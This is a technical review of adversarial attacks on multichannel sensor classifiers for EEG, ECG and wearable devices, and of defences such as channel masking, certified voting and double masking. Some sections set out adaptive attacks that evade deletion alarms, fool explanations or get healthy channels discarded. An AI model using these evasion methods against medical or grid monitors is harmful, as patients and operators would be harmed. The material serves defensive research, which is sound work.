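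Knowing which electrodes should matter is not a reliable way to predict how much masking will reduce a model's performance. On two movement tasks, Širca and colleagues found that zeroing a region that should have been irrelevant reduced most models' performance more than zeroing the region expected to carry the signal. They attribute this to eye movements in the recordings, which the models had probably learned to use.

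*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten foundation models on full and reduced sets of electrodes. The four models that accept varying sets scored higher in most configurations than the six that expect a fixed set. But the reduced sets kept the electrodes most relevant to each task, and a defender can't choose which electrodes an attacker targets.

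Averages can also hide cases where the diagnosis depends on only a few channels. A heart attack in the lower wall of the heart shows up mainly in leads II, III and aVF of an ECG. All three use the left-leg electrode, so a defender who discards it loses all of them.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *NESA*, tested a milder kind of loss in two models that match ECGs with diagnostic descriptions. They deleted tokens, the pieces into which such networks divide a recording internally. An earlier model, MELP, lost 1.0 point of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) when they deleted a random 20% of the tokens, and 7.8 points when they deleted the most important 20%. Their own model lost less than 0.1 point when they deleted the most important 20%. They trained it by repeatedly deleting the most influential tokens and matching the recording to its report using the rest. This training might also prepare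 a model for masked leads, but each token mixes information from several leads, so these results don't show how either model would perform without the lead that carries the diagnosis.

### Reconstructing the channel

When a model requires input on every channel, the defender must fill in the masked one, and the choice of replacement affects both the channel scores and the repaired prediction. One option is to reconstruct channel $c$ with a second model $h_c$, trained on clean recordings to predict that channel from the others.

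The reconstruction depends only on the other channels, so it adds no evidence beyond what they already provide. When only the ankle unit can distinguish walking from climbing stairs, a reconstructed ankle signal will look natural but can't show which the person is doing. The classifier may still give a confident answer, because its input looks complete.

Simple arithmetic can reconstruct some ECG leads exactly. Lead II always equals lead I plus lead III, so if an intruder alters lead III in the data stream, subtracting lead I from lead II restores it. This fails if someone tampers with the left-arm electrode, because that changes leads I and III by opposite amounts. The two still add up to lead II, so the reconstructed lead III contains the disturbance.

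*WearGuard* (2025) describes a reconstruction defence for wearable motion sensors. It uses a small neural network, an autoencoder, to turn corrupted signals into clean ones before classification. A second component keeps the classifier's internal representations consistent over time. Together they recovered more than 85% of the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs under four kinds of attack. A classifier that is normally 95% accurate would therefore be at least about 81% accurate under these attacks.

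WearGuard's autoencoder works from the corrupted signal, so in principle it can handle attacks on every channel, which would leave $h_c$ with no clean channels to use. However, part of the attacker's change may get through the autoencoder, whereas $h_c$ discards the suspect channel completely.

### Discounting the sensor that disagrees

A fusion model processes each sensor separately and then combines the results. Yang, Lin and colleagues found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021) that two clean sensors do little to protect an ordinary fusion model when a third is altered. They proposed a network that learns to detect the sensor that is inconsistent with the others.

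Let $z_i$ be the features that the model extracts from sensor $i$ of $m$. The odd-one-out network compares all the features and outputs $m + 1$ probabilities. Here $o_i$ is the probability that sensor $i$ has been altered, and $o_{m+1}$ is the probability that none has. The model then combines the features as

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} o_i \, e_i(z_{-i}) + o_{m+1}\, e_{m+1}(z_1, \dots, z_m),$$

where $e_i$ is a small network that uses every sensor except $i$. When $o_i$ is close to 1, sensor $i$ has almost no influence on the features that reach the final layers.

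During training, Yang and colleagues attacked each sensor in turn, using gradients of the whole defended model. They trained only the odd-one-out network and the layers that combine the features, and kept the feature extractors fixed. For car detection, this meant training about 3% of the parameters.

The table shows accuracy for the kitchen videos and film reviews, and average precision for car detection, while one sensor is under attack. The attacker knew the whole defence. The last column shows the result for a model trained without the attacked sensor. A perfect odd-one-out network would do about as well.

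| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchen videos | Images | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| | Motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| | Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Detecting cars | Camera | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| | Laser depth map | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| | Stereo depth map | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
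| | Video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| | Text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

The defence did little harm to performance on clean data. Car detection fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, while the other two tasks improved slightly, from 30.2% to 31.4% and from 79.8% to 82.0%.

How well the network found the altered sensor depended on how much the sensors overlapped. On the driving data, where all three inputs show the same scene, it was right 93–98% of the time. On the kitchen videos, where images, motion and sound carry more distinct information, it recognised only 67% of clean inputs as clean. These mistakes didn't visibly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, probably because the probabilities only shift weight between the combinations and don't remove a sensor outright.

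With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied this case, using a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) to detect objects on the road. They found that fusion usually withstood attacks on one sensor better than a single-sensor model did, whereas Yang and colleagues had found no consistent advantage. In the camera–LiDAR study, adversarial training against attacks on one sensor often backfired, and could leave the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both reduced these problems but didn't make the model much more robust.

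Odd-one-out fusion would suit worn devices, since a developer could give each device its own feature extractor. It's harder to add to a network that mixes its channels in the first layer. It also needs a separate combination for every set of channels that an attacker might alter. For 64 electrodes, that means 64 combinations for attacks on single electrodes and another 2,016 for attacks on pairs.

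### Voting over groups of channels

An attack that fools the odd-one-out network defeats the fusion defence. Voting can give a guarantee against any attack on a limited number of channels. The defender splits the channels into disjoint groups, trains a model on each, and counts each model's prediction as one vote. Suppose class A wins with $n_A$ votes and class B comes second with $n_B$.

1. Each channel belongs to one group, so altering $k$ channels affects at most $k$ models.
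2. In the worst case, each affected model switches its vote from A to B, which cuts A's lead by two.
3. After the attack, A's lead over B is still at least $n_A - n_B - 2k$. Its lead over every other class is at least as large, because those classes started with no more votes than B.

The prediction therefore can't change if

$$n_A - n_B > 2k.$$

A vote of seven to two gives a lead of five, which certifies the prediction against any change to two channels. Changing three channels could turn the vote into four to five. The proof holds however large the changes are and whatever the attacker knows, but it shows only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

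Altering five channels in one group can change only one vote, so channels that an attacker can reach together should be in the same group. If each of the three devices in the MHealth recordings has its own model, a unanimous vote is safe against one compromised device, but a vote of two to one isn't. If every group contained channels from all three devices, one compromised device could change every vote.

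Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, developed this certificate for attacks that alter a limited number of inputs ($\ell_0$ denotes that number). They had sensor networks in mind, but tested it on images and on tables of weather and house-price data. The table below shows how accuracy fell as the guarantees became stronger. For at least half of the test cases, the certificate covered the number of altered inputs shown. A weather prediction counted as accurate if it was within 3°C of the true value, and a house-price prediction if it was within 15%.

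| Data | Number of inputs | Altered inputs certified (median) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 1,024 pixels | 10 | 75.0% |
| | | 13 | 62.4% |
| Weather | 128 | 1 | 85.3% |
| | | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 84.6% |
| | | 3 | 65.5% |

A stronger certificate needs more groups, which leaves each model with fewer inputs. No model can use relationships between inputs in different groups, which could be a serious loss for EEG because the relative timing of signals at distant electrodes often matters.

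The choice of groups also has a large effect. For photographs, groups spread evenly over the picture raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. Spreading each group over the scalp might also help, since neighbouring electrodes record similar signals. But someone who tampers with three neighbouring electrodes could then change three votes, while grouping electrodes by scalp region might limit them to one.

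With more than two classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd can add a run-off in which every model votes for one of the two leading classes. The run-off uses votes that would otherwise go to classes with no chance of winning, and it raised the median certificate for photographs from 11 to 13 pixels. It would not help a seizure detector with two classes.

Their guarantee also covers changes to the training data, because a corrupted channel reaches only the model trained on its group. This would protect against someone who controls one sensor from the start. It doesn't fully cover the EEG backdoor that Meng and colleagues built with trains of pulses. The main guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't change the labels, but the backdoor attacker adds recordings with chosen labels, and every model would train on those labels.

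### Voting over random subsets

With disjoint groups, each channel contributes to only one vote. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced randomised ablation, which uses many overlapping subsets instead. The method trains one classifier on inputs with most of their values missing. To make a prediction, it runs the classifier on many random subsets of $s$ out of the $d$ input values and returns the most common answer.

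Suppose that an attacker alters $k$ inputs. Whenever a subset happens to avoid all of them, the classifier receives exactly the same data as before the attack, so its answer can't change. The share of votes for any class therefore moves by at most the probability of drawing an altered input:

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{d}{s}.$$

A class with more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the votes is sure to keep its majority. Levine and Feizi's classifier read 45 pixels at a time from 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and was right about 97% of the time. More than half of its predictions were certified against changes to any eight pixels.

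A defender could run an 18-channel seizure detector on all 816 subsets of three channels, without needing to sample them. This table compares that approach with using six fixed groups of three channels on a two-class task.

| Altered channels | Votes needed with six fixed groups | Share needed with all 816 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 6 | 67% |
| 2 | 6 of 6 | 81% |
| 3 | No certificate possible | 94% |
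| 4 | No certificate possible | No certificate possible |

The overlapping subsets can give stronger certificates, but they require 816 runs per window, compared with six for the fixed groups. Each prediction still uses only three channels.

The defender has to draw whole channels. If the defender drew individual values instead, one altered channel would count as 512 altered values out of 9,216. To keep $\Delta$ below 0.5, the classifier could read at most 12 values at a time, far too few to recognise a seizure.

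Levine and Feizi also had to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. They encoded a pixel of brightness $v$ as the pair $(v, 1 - v)$ and a missing pixel as $(0, 0)$. A similar encoding might help EEG models that perform badly when channels are set to zero, because zero is an ordinary voltage and doesn't mark a channel as missing.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends randomised ablation to models that read several kinds of input. It draws a fixed number of elements from each kind and multiplies the chances that each draw avoids the altered elements. In one test, a model recognised emotions from clips with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, reading 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames at a time. When the attacker could alter any eight frames of each kind, MMCert guaranteed a correct prediction for more than 40% of clips. Ordinary randomised ablation, which drew 3,000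 frames from the combined pool, could not guarantee a correct prediction for any clip.

The zero is weaker evidence against randomised ablation than it seems. With those settings $\Delta$ is about 0.46, so a class would need 96% of the votes. Wang and colleagues drew only 100 samples per clip. At the confidence level they required, even 100 identical answers establish only that the true share is above roughly 93%, so no clip could have passed. MMCert needed about 89%. A larger sample might have narrowed the gap.

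MMCert's guarantee holds when an attacker alters a few elements in each input. If an attacker controls the entire audio stream, every sample contains altered audio and the guarantee no longer holds. To guard against an attacker who takes over a worn device, the defender would have to treat each device as one element and leave out whole devices at a time.

### Masking twice

Both kinds of voting need specially trained models. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to get a guarantee from any finished image classifier by covering parts of the picture in two rounds. Four years later, *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still called it the state of the art among certified patch defences for images with a single label. The method carries over directly to channels. For an attacker who can alter one channel, it works as follows:

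1. Mask each channel in turn and record the predictions. If they all agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the masks whose predictions differ from the majority. For each of them, keep the mask in place and mask every other channel in turn as well.
3. If all the predictions with two masks agree with the prediction from the first mask alone, return that answer.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer from step 1.

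The result is certain to be correct if the model would classify the clean window correctly with any one or two channels masked. Suppose the attacker has altered channel $a$. Masking $a$ leaves only clean data, so at least one prediction in step 1 is correct, and the predictions can't all agree on a wrong answer. A wrong answer can't pass step 3 either, because adding the mask on $a$ produces the correct answer and breaks the agreement. If the majority is wrong, the mask on $a$ is one of those tested in step 2, and it passes because every prediction made with it is correct.

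In the toy example with an attack on channel 4, masking channel 4 gives A, while masking any other channel alone gives B. Masking any second channel along with channel 4 leaves a sum between +1.1 and +2.5, so the method returns A. This result was guaranteed because the clean window favours A by 2.5 and the two strongest channels contribute only 2.1 of that.

On the clean window in which one channel decides the prediction, the repair turns a correct prediction into a wrong one without any attack. The model predicts A when no channels are masked, but it predicts B when channel 1 is masked, and still predicts B when any second channel is masked as well. These two-mask predictions all agree, so the method returns B. The guarantee does not apply here because the model fails the two-mask condition on this window.

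On a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of images, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of images, its prediction was guaranteed to be correct whatever an attacker put in a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Sensor models may do worse, since photographs usually remain recognisable with small parts covered. Mohammadi and Zarei's tests with two silenced electrodes come close to testing the two-mask condition. SeizureTransformer's small losses are encouraging, but EEGNet's large ones suggest that many of its windows would fail it. However, these results are averages over recordings, and the condition must hold for every pair of channels on a given window.

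An 18-channel detector needs 18 runs for a window if all the masked predictions agree, and at most 171 otherwise. For 64 channels, the maximum is 2,080. The replacement for a masked channel must not depend on that channel's values, because even using its average over the window would let the attacker influence the result.

### The limit on any repair

To withstand $k$ altered channels, double masking needs a mask for each possible set of $k$ channels. The model must then be right with any two of these masks in place, which can remove up to $2k$ channels. The same doubling arises in estimating the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, from sensors under attack. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi's *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) characterises how many components can be attacked while a correct estimate remains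 possible. When an attacker controls $q$ sensors, the system must remain observable after any $2q$ sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining sensors' readings over time still determine its state.

If the condition fails, two different states produce the same readings on all but $2q$ sensors. Suppose $q$ of those $2q$ sensors report what the first state would produce, and the other $q$ report what the second state would produce. The true state could be the first, with an attacker controlling the second group, or it could be the second, with an attacker controlling the first group. The readings are identical in both cases, so no method can recover the true state from them.

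If the condition holds, the defender can recover the true state by looking for a state that matches all but at most $q$ of the sensors. The true state always matches that many. If a second state did too, the two would agree on all but at most $2q$ sensors. Under the condition, the sensors on which they agree determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

If two thermometers in the same tank read 150 and 170 degrees, a defender can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to trust. A third thermometer lets the defender identify the bad reading, as long as only one of the three is under attack. Detecting $q$ attacked sensors requires the state to remain observable after any $q$ of them are removed, while recovering the correct state requires it to remain observable after any $2q$ are removed.

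The impossibility argument also applies to classification. If a clean window of class A and a clean window of class B differ in at most $2q$ channels, no defence can be right on both when an attacker may rewrite $q$ channels. With three worn devices and one under attack, guaranteed recovery would require each device to identify the activity by itself, because removing any two leaves only one. Kurniawan and colleagues found that any two of the MHealth devices were usually enough, which supports detection but is not enough for guaranteed recovery.

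Yang and colleagues' fusion network often recovered the right answer with one of its three inputs under attack, even though it's unlikely that each input was always sufficient alone. This doesn't contradict the limit on recovery, because they restricted the size of the changes to images and sound, and changed at most one word per sentence in text. An attacker who can only slightly alter a sensor's readings can't produce every reading that another class would. The limit applies in full to an attacker who can replace the signal entirely, for example by jamming a wireless sensor.

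### Guarantees when channels share an electrode

All of these certificates are stated in terms of the number of altered inputs, but one electrode can affect many inputs. Suppose twelve models each read one ECG lead and all vote for the same diagnosis. That diagnosis is safe if up to five leads are altered. But tampering with the left-arm electrode changes eleven leads at once, which could turn the vote from twelve to zero into one to eleven.

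If each electrode feeds at most $b$ groups, an attacker on $k$ electrodes can change up to $bk$ votes. The defender then needs

$$n_A - n_B > 2bk.$$

This rule is safe but can be more cautious than necessary. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that finding the best possible guarantee for overlapping groups is NP-hard in general. If every channel depends on one reference electrode, $b$ equals the number of groups, and even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the prediction against tampering with the reference. The same is true when software subtracts the average of all electrodes from every channel, as in all the recordings that Širca and colleagues used, because each electrode then slightly influences every group, and a certificate must allow for even a small influence changing a vote.

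A defender can restore the separation by assigning electrodes to groups and giving each model only the differences between electrodes in its own group. For electrodes $a$ and $b$ measured against the same reference,

$$(e_a - e_{\text{ref}}) - (e_b - e_{\text{ref}}) = e_a - e_b,$$

so the reference cancels out, and so does a shared average. Each electrode then affects one vote and the reference affects none. The differences between chest leads of an ECG remove the arm and leg electrodes in the same way. However, every group needs at least two electrodes, which halves the largest possible number of votes. The subtraction also removes whatever the electrodes in a group have in common, so a seizure that looks much the same across the whole scalp would partly disappear from every model's input.

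## What changes when the attacker knows the defence?

The certificates for voting hold whatever the attacker knows, as long as the attacker alters no more channels than the certificate allows. Alarms and simple masking have no such guarantee. An adaptive attacker, who knows how they work, can look for an input that defeats both the model and the defence. The defender needs to know how much harder this is than fooling the model alone.

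### One objective with two goals

Suppose the attacker can reach a set $K$ of $k$ channels. Let $s(x)$ be the alarm's score for a window, such as the concentration $H$ or the inconsistency $R$, and let $q$ be its threshold. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; -J(\theta, x + \delta, y) + \lambda \max\big(0, \; s(x + \delta) - q\big),$$

where $|\delta(c,t)| \leq \epsilon$ for the channels in $K$ and $\delta(c,t) = 0$ for all the others.

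Minimising the first term raises the loss $J$ on the true class $y$, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The second term is zero while the score is at or below the threshold and grows as the score rises above it. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If it's too small, the model gives a wrong answer but the alarm goes off, and if it's too large, the alarm stays off but the model still gives the right answer. The limits on $\delta$ describe how much the attacker can change and where. An attempt succeeds only if the final prediction is wrong and the final score is no higher than $q$.

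Attacks on other detectors take a similar form. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which works with images, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, and requires a single small change to fool both. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds two detector scores to the attacker's objective, each with its own weight. The attacker can also work in stages. One attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) first gets the classifier to output a chosen wrong class, then tries to fool the detector.

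Having to fool the detector as well can only reduce the number of inputs that work for the attacker. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) argues that the inputs that fool both an image classifier and its detector are a small subset of those that fool the classifier. But some inputs still fooled both, and attacks could find them when the detector stayed the same.

The defender's scores can also help the attacker. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that gradient attribution and gradient attacks use the same calculation. If $f_y$ is the probability of the true class and the loss is $J = -\log f_y$, then

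$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{f_y} \nabla_x f_y.$$

The defender can use the gradient on the right to score each channel, and the attacker can reverse it to find the direction that raises the loss fastest.

Deletion scores are also vulnerable to a white-box attacker. The same network computes the prediction with a channel missing, so the attacker can calculate how each change to the input would affect $R$. For an 18-channel detector, this takes up to 19 forward and backward passes per step, compared with one for an ordinary gradient attack.

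### Evading single deletions

In the six-channel toy classifier, the channels contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 on the clean window, which add up to +2.5 for class A. An attacker who controlled only channel 4 could flip the prediction, but deleting that channel restored the original prediction.

Now suppose the attacker controls channels 4 and 5 and sets each to −2.3. The other four add up to +2.2, so the total is −2.4 and the model predicts B. Deleting either altered channel leaves −0.1, so the model still predicts B. No channel is critical, and the concentration $H$ is 0.32, lower than the clean window's 0.41.

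This attack needs a larger change than just flipping the prediction, which only requires lowering the total by 2.5. For the flipped prediction to survive the deletion of any single channel, each altered channel must outweigh the 2.2 by itself, so both must go below −2.2. That takes a change of 2.4 in channel 4 and 2.3 in channel 5, or 4.7 in total.

The same reasoning works for any number of channels. Let $E > 0$ be the total amount by which the unaltered channels favour the right answer, and let $p_i$ be the amount by which altered channel $i$ favours the wrong one.

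1. The wrong class leads by $M = \sum_i p_i - E$.
2. Deleting altered channel $i$ leaves a lead of $M - p_i$, so the attacker needs $p_i < M$ for every $i$.
3. Adding up these $k$ conditions gives $\sum_i p_i < kM$, or $M + E < kM$.

The wrong class must therefore lead by

$$M > \frac{E}{k-1}.$$

Equal values of $p_i$ meet this condition, so no stricter one applies to the altered channels. If an unaltered channel also favours the wrong class, $M$ has to exceed its contribution too, or deleting that channel would flip the prediction.

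With $k = 1$, the third step requires $M + E < M$, which is impossible. The table gives the limits the attacker must exceed for several sets of channels.

| Channels under control | Sum of the others | Lead needed for B | Total change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 and 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 3 to 5 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 3.45 |
| 2 to 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.83 |
| All six | none | 0.2 | 2.7 |

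An attacker on all six channels needs only slightly more, 2.7 instead of 2.5. The extra 0.2 is needed only because channel 6 already favours B and would otherwise become critical itself.

Limiting what each channel can contribute makes evasion harder. For the attack to succeed after the defender deletes one altered channel, the other $k - 1$ must together outweigh $E$, so at least one of them must contribute more than $E/(k-1)$. If no channel could contribute more than 2.0 in either direction, the attacker on channels 4 and 5 would fail. A real sensor has a limited range, but the defender would have to find out how much readings within that range can contribute to the model's output.

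The result for one channel doesn't depend on the model being additive. Deleting the altered channel removes the attacker's change, provided that the values used to fill the channel don't depend on the deleted ones. The model then makes the same prediction as it would for the clean window without that channel. If that prediction is correct, the deletion changes the model's output and exposes the attack. If it's wrong, the attack can go undetected, as when only the ankle unit can distinguish walking from climbing stairs.

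The defender can also delete several channels at once. If they try every set of $j$ channels, the attacker needs

$$M > \frac{jE}{k-j},$$

which is impossible when $k \leq j$. Deleting channels 4 and 5 together brings the total back to +2.2. Testing larger sets takes more computation, and more clean windows will have a set whose deletion changes the prediction. Deleting whole devices avoids much of the extra computation. An attacker who controls all nine channels of an ankle unit is then in the same position as someone who controls one channel.

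All of this assumes the alarm sounds whenever a deletion changes the prediction. Raising its threshold to avoid false alarms makes evasion easier. With a threshold of 2.0 on $R$, for example, the attacker can set channels 4 and 5 to −1.2 each. The total is then −0.2, and deleting either channel leaves +1.0, so $R$ is 1.0, below the threshold. This attack takes a total change of 2.7, far less than 4.7.

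### Fabricating the explanation

An attacker can also target the method that scores the channels. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler). The attacker chooses a wrong class and a region of the recording for the explanation to highlight, and TSEF searches for a small change to the recording that produces both.

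Ordinary attacks often disturb the explanation, which might warn a defender. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-step attack that alters every value. If the recording has $d$ values and the chosen region $\Omega$ contains $|\Omega|$ of them, the expected attribution outside the region is at least

$$c\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

under certain technical conditions, where $c$ is a positive constant. The misplaced attribution therefore grows with the size of the recording. TSEF limits the problem by selecting connected stretches of signal and strengthening or weakening some of their frequencies.

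TSEF was tested against integrated gradients and TIMEX++, an explanation method designed for time series. In these tests, no value could change by more than 10% of the recording's range. Alignment measures how well the highest-scoring values match the chosen region, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Data | Explanation method | Alignment under projected gradient descent | Alignment under TSEF | Chosen wrong class reached by TSEF |
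|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 channels | TIMEX++ | 0.26 | 0.85 | 85% |
| Synthetic, 4 channels | TIMEX++ | 0.48 | 0.66 | 79% |
| Synthetic, 4 channels | Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.33 | 78% |
| Human activities, 17 channels | TIMEX++ | 0.70 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Human activities, 17 channels | Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.71 | 59% |

For the activity data, the chosen region was the top 10% of values in the clean window's explanation. TSEF changed the predicted activity while keeping the explanation close to the original. TSEF and projected gradient descent reached the wrong activity about equally often (60% and 59%), but projected gradient descent disturbed the explanation more.

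The attacker still faces a trade-off between changing the prediction and matching the chosen region. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to changing the prediction, the attack succeeded more often but matched the region less well. Integrated gradients was harder to steer than TIMEX++ in the tests on multichannel data.

These tests measured alignment over individual values, whereas a channel alarm sums the scores over time. An explanation that matches the original could also look wrong for the new prediction. If the model now predicts "running" but the explanation is typical of sitting, a defender who compares explanations within each activity might notice. The attacker could then aim for an explanation typical of running.

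TSEF needs gradients from both the explanation method and the classifier, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it against channel deletion. They note that explanation methods that alter the input generally need a different kind of attack. Deleting whole channels may be an exception, because with fixed replacement values the classifier's own gradients are enough. However, a deletion score is harder to fake than a heatmap, because the attacker has to change what the model predicts when each channel is missing, as in the two-channel attack above.

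### Moving the changes to less watched sensors

If a defender monitors some sensors more closely than others, an attacker can concentrate the changes on the rest. *STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026), a preprint by one of the researchers behind the device-by-device alarm, applies this idea to the MHealth recordings. Gyroscopes and magnetometers are usually noisier than accelerometers and ECG leads, so changes to them might be harder to notice. STAR-RL multiplies the changes by 1.5 on the noisier sensors and by 0.5 on the others. A reinforcement-learning controller chooses among four gradient-based attack strategies during the attack.

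The attack made the model predict a chosen wrong activity 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for projected gradient descent. But there is only weak evidence that it moved the changes to the noisier sensors. Those sensors received 51.35% of the perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared values), slightly less than their 52.2% share of the channels (12 of 23). If the changes had been equal before the scaling, they would have received about 91% of the energy. The average perturbation was also 1.7 times as long as that of projected gradient descent, which might make it easier to notice.

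Kurniawan didn't test the attack against a detector. Even if the changes had moved to a noisy gyroscope, an alarm that measures dependence could still detect them, because a prediction that relies on the gyroscope changes when the defender deletes it. Moving the changes would help the attacker more against alarms that check each sensor's signal quality or test only the most important channels. In MHealth, every noisy sensor shares a device with an accelerometer, so deleting all of a device's channels together would cover both.

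### Getting a healthy channel masked

An attacker can turn a repair against the defender by making it discard good data. In the toy example, suppose the attacker controls only channel 4 and lowers it from 0.2 to −1.3. The model still predicts A, but with less evidence:

| Deleted channel | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

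Channel 1 is now the only critical channel, although the attacker never touched it. If the defender masks it, the prediction changes from A to B. The attacker changed channel 4 by 1.5, but a change slightly above 1.3 would have been enough. Without the repair, the same error would have required a change of more than 2.5.

Double masking avoids this mistake. When the defender masks channel 4 as well as channel 1, the sum becomes +1.1 and the prediction returns to A. The predictions with channel 1 masked therefore disagree, and the method keeps the majority answer, A. Double masking is reliable only if the model still predicts correctly with any two channels masked.

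The idea is older than most work on adversarial inputs for deep models. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013), in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*, studied control centres that estimate a power grid's state by finding the one that best fits the meter readings. If the remaining errors are too large, the centre removes the meter with the largest normalised error and fits the rest again, repeating until the errors are acceptable.

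The attacker deliberately triggers this check with false readings that make healthy meters appear to be wrong. The centre then removes the healthy meters and relies on the false readings. The attacker needs to know the grid's electrical parameters but not the meters' current readings.

Kim and colleagues compared this with an attack that never sets off the check, which requires control of a critical set of meters. Removing a critical set leaves too little data to determine the grid's state, but removing only part of it does not. Under a condition they derive, an attacker who gets healthy meters removed needs to control only half of such a set, and can make the error in the estimate as large as they like. This matches the limit on recovering a system's state, where tolerating $q$ attacked sensors requires that the state can still be determined after removing any $2q$ sensors.

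*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (2014) showed that an attacker can design a data attack on state estimation by observing only some of the sensors. In a test on a network with 118 nodes, the attacker controlled three meters and made four healthy ones look suspect.

Both papers study a mathematical estimator rather than a deep network, but a repair that masks whichever channel looks suspicious has the same weakness. If staff respond to repeated alarms by disconnecting a healthy device, the damage will last longer than one window.

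### Testing random sets of channels

When there are too many sets of channels to test them all, a defender can choose sets at random so that the attacker doesn't know which ones to prepare for. In the toy example, setting channels 4 and 5 to −2.5 each makes the attack survive the deletion of any one channel. Of the 15 possible pairs, only deleting channels 4 and 5 together exposes it.

If the defender tests one random pair per window, each test has a 1 in 15 chance of exposing the attack. A monitor that makes a prediction every two seconds would detect a continuous attack within a minute about 87% of the time. Random testing does little against an attacker who needs only one wrong prediction.

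Testing all 15 pairs would expose the attack, so choosing sets at random is useful mainly when there are too many to test them all. With 64 channels, a random set of three would almost never match the three that an attacker altered. Deleting a random half of the channels would remove all three about 12% of the time, but it would probably also change many clean predictions, judging by Širca and colleagues' tests on clean recordings.

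The attacker can also prepare for the random choice of channels. They can replace the alarm term in the objective with its average over many random sets of channels, and look for a change that usually goes undetected. Spreading the change over more channels helps the attacker, because fewer of the sets contain all the changed channels.

Random choices can also make a defence look stronger than it is by making the gradients less useful to the attacker. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an image study, combined a classifier with a detector by treating "adversarial" as an extra class. One of the joint attacks succeeded less often than expected, and the study suggests this was probably because the combined model gave it a weaker gradient signal. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attack failed to find inputs that fool the defence,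 even though they exist.

### Combining several scores

A defender could use deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values together, so that an attacker who fools one method might fail against another. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) similarly argues that having to fool two image detectors places another constraint on the attacker. *A Few Large Shifts* found that each of its two scores was generally most vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at it.

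Some of Wang and colleagues' results also support this. They used TSEF to attack one classifier and explanation method, then tested the altered recordings on a separately trained pair. Recordings made to attack TIMEX, an earlier method, had an alignment of 0.42 when tested on TIMEX++, about half the 0.85 from attacking TIMEX++ directly. The second classifier still assigned them to the attacker's chosen class 68% of the time.

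An attacker who knows all the methods can add a term for each one to the attack's objective. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) found that its combination of detectors did better against attacks that targeted one detector at a time than against attacks that targeted all of them at once. It concludes that the only solution to simultaneous attacks would be to train a better detector.

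Using several methods also doesn't help when no single channel is critical. In the two-channel attack, deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give channels 4 and 5 scores of the same size, 2.3 each. They agree because the scores are correct, and the prediction doesn't depend on either channel alone.

The defender must also decide how to combine the results. If any one method can raise the alarm, the methods' false alarms add up, but if every method must detect the attack, the attacker needs to fool only one. Attribution methods often disagree even about clean recordings, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack.

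### Keeping the threshold secret

An attacker who doesn't know the alarm's threshold can't tell exactly how far the score has to fall, but can allow for this by making a larger change. In the toy example, setting channels 4 and 5 to −3.5 each gives the attacked window an $R$ of −1.3, the same as the clean window. The attacked window's concentration is 0.36, still below the clean window's 0.41. The total change is 7.3, compared with 4.7 for an attacker who knows the threshold is zero.

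The defender has to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at an acceptable level, so an attacker with similar clean recordings and a similar model could compute the scores and estimate the threshold.

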